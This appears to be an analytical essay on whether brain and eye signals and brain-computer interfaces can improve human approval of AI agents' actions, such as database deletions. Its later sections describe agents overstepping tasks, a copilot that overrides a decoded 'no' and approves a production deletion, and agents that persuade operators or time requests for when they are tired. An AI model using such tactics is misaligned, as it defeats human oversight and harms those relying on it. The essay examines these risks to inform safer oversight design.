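A system can also measure how busy or attentive a person is over a longer period. According to Alimardani and Hiraki, most EEG methods for this measure the strength of brain activity in certain frequency bands. Their example is a car that detects drowsiness and sounds an alarm or changes the temperature. They also note that findings differ on which brain regions matter, and that stress or frustration can distort estimates of workload.

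In *Biocybernetic System Evaluates Indices of Operator Engagement in Automated Task*, NASA researchers Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) used EEG to estimate how engaged people were in a simulated flight task. When engagement fell, the system handed part of the task back to the person, and when engagement rose, the system took that part back. This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion of short periods of manual control, except that the operator's brain activity determines when those periods occur.

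*Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (Wilson and Russell, 2007) combined brain, eye and heart measurements to detect when operators of simulated drones were overloaded. Help given at those times improved performance more than help given at random times. Since operators got help in both conditions, this is good evidence that the measurements contained useful information about when to help.

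Gaze is easier to measure outside a laboratory. Some cars with automated steering use a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road, and warn the driver or slow the car if not. Such a camera could have detected that the Uber operator was looking at her phone, long before the car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg.

An approval system for AI agents could use such measurements to delay deletions and other non-urgent requests until the operator is less busy, or to send them to someone else. But better performance in a drone simulator doesn't show that reviewers would stop destructive commands more often, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, gaze and heart rate didn't reliably indicate who had fixed a hidden defect.

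### Alertness and understanding

An operator can be alert, look directly at a dangerous command and approve it because it seems right. Measures of attention would be normal, and there would be no error response because the operator hasn't noticed an error. The table compares what the different signals would probably show.

| Operator's state | Gaze and workload | Error response |
|---|---|---|
| Looking elsewhere, like the Uber operator | Show inattention | Unlikely |
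| Attentive but mistaken, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado | Look normal | Unlikely |
| Attentive and aware of the mistake | Look normal | Likely, though a classifier may miss it |
| Surprised by a harmless action | Look normal | Possible |

The experiments mostly avoided the second case by making the correct answer obvious. A light showed which object Baxter should pick, and a marked path showed where the object should go next, so people only had to compare the machine's movement with the answer they had been shown. A developer who sees `dropdb -f shop_prod` has to know what the command does and remember which database holds the customers' orders, and better electrodes won't help a developer who doesn't.

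An error response is at best evidence that something didn't match the person's expectations. Somon and colleagues report that the dip in voltage can follow even good news if it is unexpected. The later rise is more closely linked to being aware of an error, but a person can be aware that something is wrong without understanding what it is or how much damage it could do. If an agent solves a problem in an unusual but safe way, the operator's surprise could trigger an unnecessary stop.

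Harmful side effects may be especially hard to detect this way. Dimova-Edeleva and colleagues cite earlier evidence that unexpected events may produce no error response if they don't prevent the person from completing the task. An agent's overreach often doesn't. For example, if an agent resets the test database as asked but also copies a password, the developer may feel only relief that the job is finished.

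Reading also complicates the measurement. Somon and colleagues point out that the systems in earlier studies all made movements that people could anticipate, whereas many automated systems don't move at all. An agent's command appears on the screen at once, but the operator might read the important word three seconds later or skip it. A classifier could search the EEG continuously, but this would raise more false alarms. An eye tracker could show when the operator looked at the word, but people can look at a word without reading it.

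A missing error response therefore shouldn't count as approval. Lopes-Dias and colleagues' classifier missed 30% of errors even though they were very obvious, since the arm had stopped responding to the person steering it. An agent that ran a destructive command whenever it detected no error response would be treating inattention and ignorance as agreement.

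## How direct interfaces could change oversight

The classifiers in these experiments estimate what an operator thinks of a machine's action. Several companies also want people to instruct AI systems through brain or muscle signals, and some founders describe this as a way for humans to keep control of AI. Companies and researchers have demonstrated part of this in people. Other claims are inferences from those results, and some are speculation about devices nobody has built.

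### Implants, wristbands and plans

Only about a hundred people had received an implanted brain-computer interface in a clinical trial by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has had more than 30 participants. In November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this permission isn't approval of the implant itself.

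Neuralink's implant records neurons in the motor cortex, which controls movement. The user tries to move a hand, and software turns the recorded activity into cursor movements. Synchron's implant, a mesh tube, reaches the same area through a vein, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. Meta sells a wristband that reads the electrical activity of muscles at the wrist and lets the wearer control smart glasses with small finger movements.

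| Interface | Users | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's implant | More than 30 in trials | Cursor control at 11.32 bits per second, typing at up to 40 words a minute |
| Synchron's first implant | 10 in trials | Email, messages, web browsing and shopping |
| Paradromics' implant | 1 in the first report | A live phone conversation in the user's own words |
| BrainGate's typing implant | 2 in one study | 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong |
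| Meta's wristband | On sale since September 2025 | Handwriting without a pen at about 21 words a minute |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's publications, gives 8 to 10 bits per second for an able-bodied person with a mouse, so Neuralink's record is slightly faster than using a mouse. ETV Bharat (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked this comparison. Scores also depend on the task, so results from different laboratories aren't directly comparable.

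The typing result comes from Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Paradromics reported the phone conversation in a 2026 press release. Meta's researchers published the wristband's speed in *Nature* in 2025. They tested it on people whose recordings were not used to train the software.

These are the best results from small groups, and the devices still fail. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that Synchron paused trials of its second implant because a cable inside the body didn't carry signals properly. The company says it found no safety problem. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, lost control of his cursor weeks after surgery, when some of the implant's threads came out of his brain. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer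 interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds the safety evidence fragmented and warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that risk, but a developer with working hands has much less to gain from an implant.

OpenAI's involvement in brain interfaces is still at the planning stage. In January 2026 it invested in Merge Labs, a company co-founded by Sam Altman that raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) predicts that brain interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI, helped by AI software that can interpret people's intent from "limited and noisy signals", but it reports no results. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Merge wants to use methods such as ultrasound and avoid implants in brain tissue. Il Sole 24 Ore's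 *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which relays a report from *Nature*, says the technology will take decades to develop.

### Where the time goes

A direct interface shortens the time between deciding and acting, which is a small part of the time spent supervising an agent. In Hossain's experiment, people with the most effective display took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request. If moving the mouse and clicking took one of those seconds, an interface that sent the answer instantly would save 3% of the time. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each prompt when they approved every action, so saving the same second would cut their time by about an eighth. A faster way to answer wouldn't shorten the rest, which people spend mostly on reading the request and working out what it would do.

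The limit on speed may be in the person rather than the device. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act on information at about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and playing video games. They predicted that a brain implant would run at about the same rate, and Neuralink's 11.32 bits per second is close to that.

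Paradromics reports a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. It took these measurements over ten months after implantation, but its first long-term human user got the device only in June 2026, so the data presumably come from animals. They show how much information the electrodes can carry, not how fast a person can make decisions.

Some direct interfaces could take longer to stop an agent than pressing a button. The ultrasound headset that Merge's rival Bridge Neurotech is developing measures blood flow in the brain, which lags neural activity by a second or more. Most people could press a button in that time.

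A faster interface is useful when someone has understood the problem but can't reach the controls. Summer Yue could have stopped her email agent sooner with an interface she was wearing, though a working stop button on her phone would have been enough. Arbaugh has a much better reason to want a direct interface, because before his implant he moved a cursor by tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. The clearest demonstrated benefit of these devices is that they give control to people who can't use their hands, which would let some of them supervise agents for a living.

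Direct interfaces might make agents less likely to overreach by giving them more information about what their users want. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes joining Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain recordings taken outside the skull into text. She imagines a coding agent that relabels a chart when she finds the labels confusing, without her typing a request. This is speculation by someone with a stake in the product, and she compares the current models to GPT-2, an early language model.

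But a decoder can only read thoughts the person has. The developer who asked for a reset of `shop_test` wasn't thinking about the customers' orders, so even a perfect decoder would have found no instruction to leave them alone.

### How late a person can cancel

Some of the claimed speed would come from acting before the person's hand moves. For about a second before a voluntary movement, a slow change in voltage called the readiness potential builds up over the motor areas of the brain, and an interface could in principle detect it and act on it.

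In *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements* (2016), Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can still change their minds at that stage. Participants earned points for pressing a foot button while a light was green and lost points for pressing it after the light turned red. A computer trained to recognise each person's readiness potential tried to turn the light red just before they moved. Participants could cancel the movement if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began, but if it changed later, they moved anyway.

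A readiness potential predicts a movement that the person can still cancel. An interface that acted as soon as the signal appeared would act one second before the movement, but for about 800 milliseconds of that second the person could still have changed their mind. If the interface waited until the person could no longer cancel the movement, it would gain only about 200 milliseconds.

The readiness potential may not mark the start of a decision. Schurger and colleagues argued in 2012 that it largely reflects random fluctuations in brain activity, which are high when people move for no particular reason. On that view, an interface that acted on the early part of the signal would sometimes be acting on noise.

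The experiment is limited evidence about approval because pressing a pedal in a game needs no understanding, while deciding whether to delete a database takes seconds or minutes of thought before any movement starts. The 200-millisecond limit applies to cancelling a simple movement, so it doesn't show how long people need to reconsider a judgment.

Someone who clicks "yes" on their sixtieth prompt without reading it has hardly decided anything, so a click is not always a better sign of a decision than a decoded impulse. A click does have two advantages. The person must complete a movement that they could have stopped, and both they and anyone who checks the log can tell when they answered. A decoded impulse could have the same advantages if the system displayed the decoded answer and waited for a separate, deliberate confirmation, but that step would use up most of the time saved by the direct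 interface.

In *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex* (2025), Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that people with implants only imagined saying. They also showed that a system could separate deliberate commands from other thoughts by ignoring inner speech until the user imagined an unusual phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. An agent's operator could use such a phrase to confirm a deletion. This would show that the operator meant to confirm, but not that they had understood the command.

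### Noll on weapons that read the brain

Weapons that act on an operator's impulse raise a legal problem, which Gregor Noll, a scholar of international law, described in *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014). The laws of war require an attacker to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Noll argued that this judgment depends on language, because someone has to interpret the rules, apply them to the case and be able to give reasons. If a weapon acts on a soldier's brain response before the soldier is aware of it, nobody has made that judgment, even though a human brain was part of the system.

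Part of the technology already existed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had tested a system in which a person watched camera images while electrodes picked up the brain's response to possible threats. In 2012 DARPA reported that adding the brain signals to the computer's own detections cut false alarms from 810 an hour to 5. The test showed that brain signals can help find targets, but the system didn't fire at anything, and a person could still think about what it had found.

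One reply to Noll is that soldiers already fire by trained reflex, without putting the law into words, and the law doesn't forbid that. Their commanders have done much of the legal reasoning beforehand, in training and in the rules about when to fire. But while a reflex may be good enough for recognising a tank, it may be much less reliable for judging whether destroying the tank justifies the danger to a nearby school. Noll's argument is therefore strongest for attacks that could harm civilians, where someone must weigh that harm against the military gain.

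Noll's argument also suggests a test for approving an agent's actions, which is whether the person can give a reason for the approval. Someone who has judged a deletion can say why it is acceptable, for instance because a script can rebuild `shop_test`. A log that contains only a decoded "yes" doesn't show that the person had a reason. That would make it hard to satisfy the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires somebody who understands what the system can do.

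### When the machine fills in the intention

Brain signals are noisy, so engineers add software that guesses what the user is trying to do. This is called shared control, because the person's input and the machine's decisions jointly determine each action. *Brain-Computer Interface Control with Artificial Intelligence Copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which three healthy people and one paralysed man wore electrode caps and tried to move a cursor to targets, or to have a robotic arm move blocks to marked places. One AI copilot helped steer the cursor, and another used a camera to locate the blocks and helped the arm pick them up and put them down.

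With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets in the same time. He also completed the robotic arm task, which he couldn't do without it. The improvement is large, but its size is uncertain because the study had only four participants.

In a simple version of shared control, the system blends two commands:

u = (1 − α)·u_person + α·u_machine

Here u is the movement that the system makes, and α is the machine's share of it, from 0 to 1. The person has full control when α is 0, and their signal has no effect when α is 1. A copilot can raise α as its estimate of the goal becomes more certain, so the person may have less influence at the end of a movement than at the beginning.

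The machine also has to infer the goal, and it does so by combining the signal with what people usually want. This works well for a cursor, because a wrong guess is visible and easy to correct. It could go badly wrong for approvals. Suppose a copilot has learned that a developer wants to approve 97% of requests, the approval rate among Claude Code users, and that its decoder tells "yes" from "no" correctly 80% of the time. The developer reads a request to delete `shop_prod` and thinks "no", and the decoder gets it right. By Bayes' rule, the copilot calculates the probability that the developer meant "yes" as

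0.97 × 0.2 ÷ (0.97 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.8) = 0.89

The copilot concludes that it probably misread the signal and approves the deletion. If the decoder had read "yes", the probability that the developer wanted to approve would have been 0.99, so the copilot approves every request whatever the developer thinks. A decoded "no" would prevent approval only if the decoder were right more than 97% of the time. A designer could avoid this by having the copilot approve only above a probability of, say, 95%. The copilot would then stop at the decoded "no", but it would also have to ask again after about a fifth of the requests that the developer wanted to approve.

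This example is an inference about a product that nobody sells, but language models already fill gaps in decoded text. The BrainGate typing system passes its output through a language model to produce coherent sentences. Such a model is good at correcting a misspelled word because it predicts which words are likely, but it would be little help in choosing between `shop_test` and `shop_prod`, which are both plausible database names.

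Bashkansky's vision goes further. In one scene, she is making coffee and briefly thinks about a candidate she will meet for lunch the next day. The agent decides that she might want an updated chart for the conversation and starts work on it. She calls this future "literally a human-in-the-loop vision", though nobody requests or approves the chart before the agent starts. A needless chart does no harm, but a developer who idly wonders whether the shop still needs its old order records would want the agent to do nothing.

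In choosing the chart, Bashkansky had the thought, Conduit's model turned it into words, and the agent picked the task. As the software does more of this work, the person's feeling of control becomes weaker evidence of actual control. In The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, one Neuralink participant said of a new decoder that the cursor "just glided where I wanted it to go". That is a good sign of control when the user has already picked a target visible on the screen. It would be weaker evidence if the user had only a vague wish and the software had suggested the target.

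One practical way to check whether the person chose an action is to replay the event with random noise in place of their signal. If the copilot still takes the same action, the signal contributed nothing, and recording the action as the person's choice would be wrong. In the example with the 97% approval rate, the deletion would fail this test. Companies could run the test only if they kept the raw signal and the copilot's settings, which creates a privacy problem.

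The error responses that Dimova-Edeleva and colleagues measured might help identify who made a mistake, but they reflect whom the person blames, which may be wrong.

### Influence from the agent to the operator

An agent that can explain its actions can also persuade its operator to approve them. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study tested text and speech, and measured opinions and donations, so it is an inference that an agent could equally well persuade a developer that a deletion is safe. The inference is reasonable because the developer often knows less about the command than the agent does.

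Persuasive explanations may also be less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their factual claims less reliable. Human reviewers usually see the agent's explanations, unlike Anthropic's automated reviewer.

A channel that reads or stimulates the brain could add to this influence.

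| Channel | What an agent could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Text and speech | Argue for approval | Demonstrated for opinions and donations, inferred for approvals |
| Measures of attention | Ask when the operator is least likely to object | Inferred |
| Signs of doubt | Reword a request until the doubt disappears | Speculative |
| Brain stimulation | Produce an urge or make the operator less cautious | Demonstrated in patients with crude effects, speculative for agents |

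An agent that could detect tiredness and always asked for approval when the operator was most tired might face less than a third as many refusals, judging by how far the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers fell during a session. Even if nobody intended this, an agent trained to get its requests approved and given a measure of the operator's workload could learn by trial and error that tired people are more likely to approve them. Giving such measurements only to the program that schedules the prompts would remove the opportunity.

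Brain stimulation can change what people want to do, at least crudely. Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the parietal cortex of patients during brain surgery, and the patients reported a desire to move a hand, an arm or their lips. With stronger stimulation, they believed they had moved when they hadn't. Frank and colleagues (2007) studied people with Parkinson's disease who had implants that stimulate a deep region of the brain. People normally slow down when a choice is difficult, but these patients didn't when the stimulation was on.

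These results show that a device can create a feeling of intention and can make people hastier, but not that it can create a specific belief, such as that `shop_prod` is a test database. None of the interfaces in the table above stimulates the brain. Arbaugh's implant reads movement signals, and he sees the computer's response on a screen, although Vance writes that he would have AI "fused right into his brain".

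Bashkansky hopes that by 2035, devices that write to the brain will let people get "flashes of intuition" from their AI. This might be pleasant in ordinary thinking, but it would be dangerous for oversight. An operator can recognise a prompt on a screen as a claim from the agent and decide to check it, but would have no obvious reason to check the same claim if it felt like a hunch.

### Security, mental privacy and pressure from employers

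If a brain signal can authorise an action, anyone who can forge or replay the signal can authorise it too. A stolen password poses the same risk, but its owner can change it much more easily than they can change a pattern of brain activity. The approval program should therefore treat a decoded "yes" like any other message from a device that might have been hacked.

Attackers might also change the decoder, which determines what each signal means. Neuralink restored Arbaugh's cursor by altering the algorithm that reads his brain activity, which shows that a company can change the link between a person's brain and a computer long after the operation. Neuralink also plans an interface that would let other software use signals from the motor cortex, according to a company post quoted by ETV Bharat. More programs would then depend on the decoder, and more people would have a reason to attack it.

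Martinovic and colleagues (2012) showed that a cheap consumer EEG headset can reveal private information. They recorded people's brain responses to images such as bank cards and numbers. Using these responses reduced the uncertainty in guessing private details, such as a person's bank, by roughly 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. An agent with access to both the screen and the headset could in principle run the same test during ordinary work.

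Paradromics says recordings from its first participant's brain implant let its researchers distinguish attempted speech, imagined speech and listening, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*. Kunz and colleagues, also using implants, could sometimes detect numbers that people were counting silently. This is still far from reading someone's mind at will. Kozlov (2025) reports that two researchers who decode brain scans consider private thoughts out of reach, because their methods need the person's consent and cooperation. One of them, Alexander Huth, said nobody had "yet" shown otherwise.

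A headset that reads an operator's brain activity to catch an agent's mistakes could also record signs of stress and frustration. According to Alimardani and Hiraki, people have less control over signs of emotion in their brain activity than over their faces or voices. They also report that there is no consistent method for reading those signs during natural activity. An employer could still misuse poor measurements. For example, a developer might lose a promotion because a headset wrongly recorded that they were anxious whenever they reviewed deletions.

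UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on national and state laws, such as California's AB 1883, which restricts the collection of employees' neural data.

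Consent is a weak protection when people could lose their jobs for refusing. Mining and transport companies already use headbands that monitor workers for fatigue, and a tired truck driver is a danger to other people. An employer could also cite danger to others to justify monitoring someone who approves deletions of customer data. That argument is weaker because nobody has shown that measuring attention prevents destructive approvals. Until someone does, an employer can reduce the danger from tired reviewers with shorter shifts and fewer prompts, neither of which requires brain data.

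The pressure might also come from competition. Bloomberg reports that investors and entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. If interfaces made operators much more productive, those who refused them could struggle to find work even if no employer required one. This is speculative, since no published result shows a healthy worker doing a job better with a brain interface than with a keyboard.

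### Merging as a way to stay in control

Musk has made the best-known case that humans should connect more closely to AI. BBC Science Focus' *Your brain may not be private for much longer* reports that he considers "human/AI symbiosis" important for the whole species, but it questions his motives. In a 2017 interview that Bashkansky quotes, Musk said that with a close enough connection, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'" but part of the person. Altman wrote the same year that merging with AI was probably the best outcome, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict.

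Approval prompts work only if people can keep up with a separate agent, and they often can't. Direct interfaces are appealing because, if the AI's abilities became a person's own, there would be no separate agent to supervise, just as people don't supervise their own memory.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised an early objection to direct interfaces in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the eyes already send the brain far more information than it can use, so the main limit is understanding, which a faster connection wouldn't improve. Supporters can answer that future devices might also do some of the understanding. In that case the AI would be doing the thinking, and a person who received its conclusions would still have to trust or check them.

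A fast connection also doesn't give two parties the same goals. Musk compared the AI's relationship to the cortex, the outer part of the brain, with the cortex's relationship to the limbic system, an older part involved in emotion and drives. In his optimistic account, the cortex uses its intelligence to serve the limbic system's drives, and an AI layer would serve the whole person in the same way. But evolution shaped both brain parts together to keep one body alive, whereas a company would train the AI layer, update it and decide its purpose. The analogy therefore assumes that the AI layer would serve the person, which is what it is supposed to show.

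Altman's version has a further gap because even if some people merged with AI systems, other systems would keep running without anyone attached. These wouldn't have to wait for a human brain working at about 10 bits per second, so a company under pressure to move fast would have a reason to prefer them. Like approval prompts, merging would then need a rule that stops organisations from leaving the human out.

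AI agents are also advancing much faster than brain interfaces. Coding agents can already delete production databases, while brain interfaces have reached about a hundred trial participants, and Merge's approach may take decades. Supporters expect AI to speed up interface development, and OpenAI plans to develop AI models with Merge for that purpose. Bashkansky adds that society could choose to develop AI more slowly. That would give interfaces more time to mature, but it would do the same for cheaper protections such as narrow credentials and separate backups, which already work without an interface.
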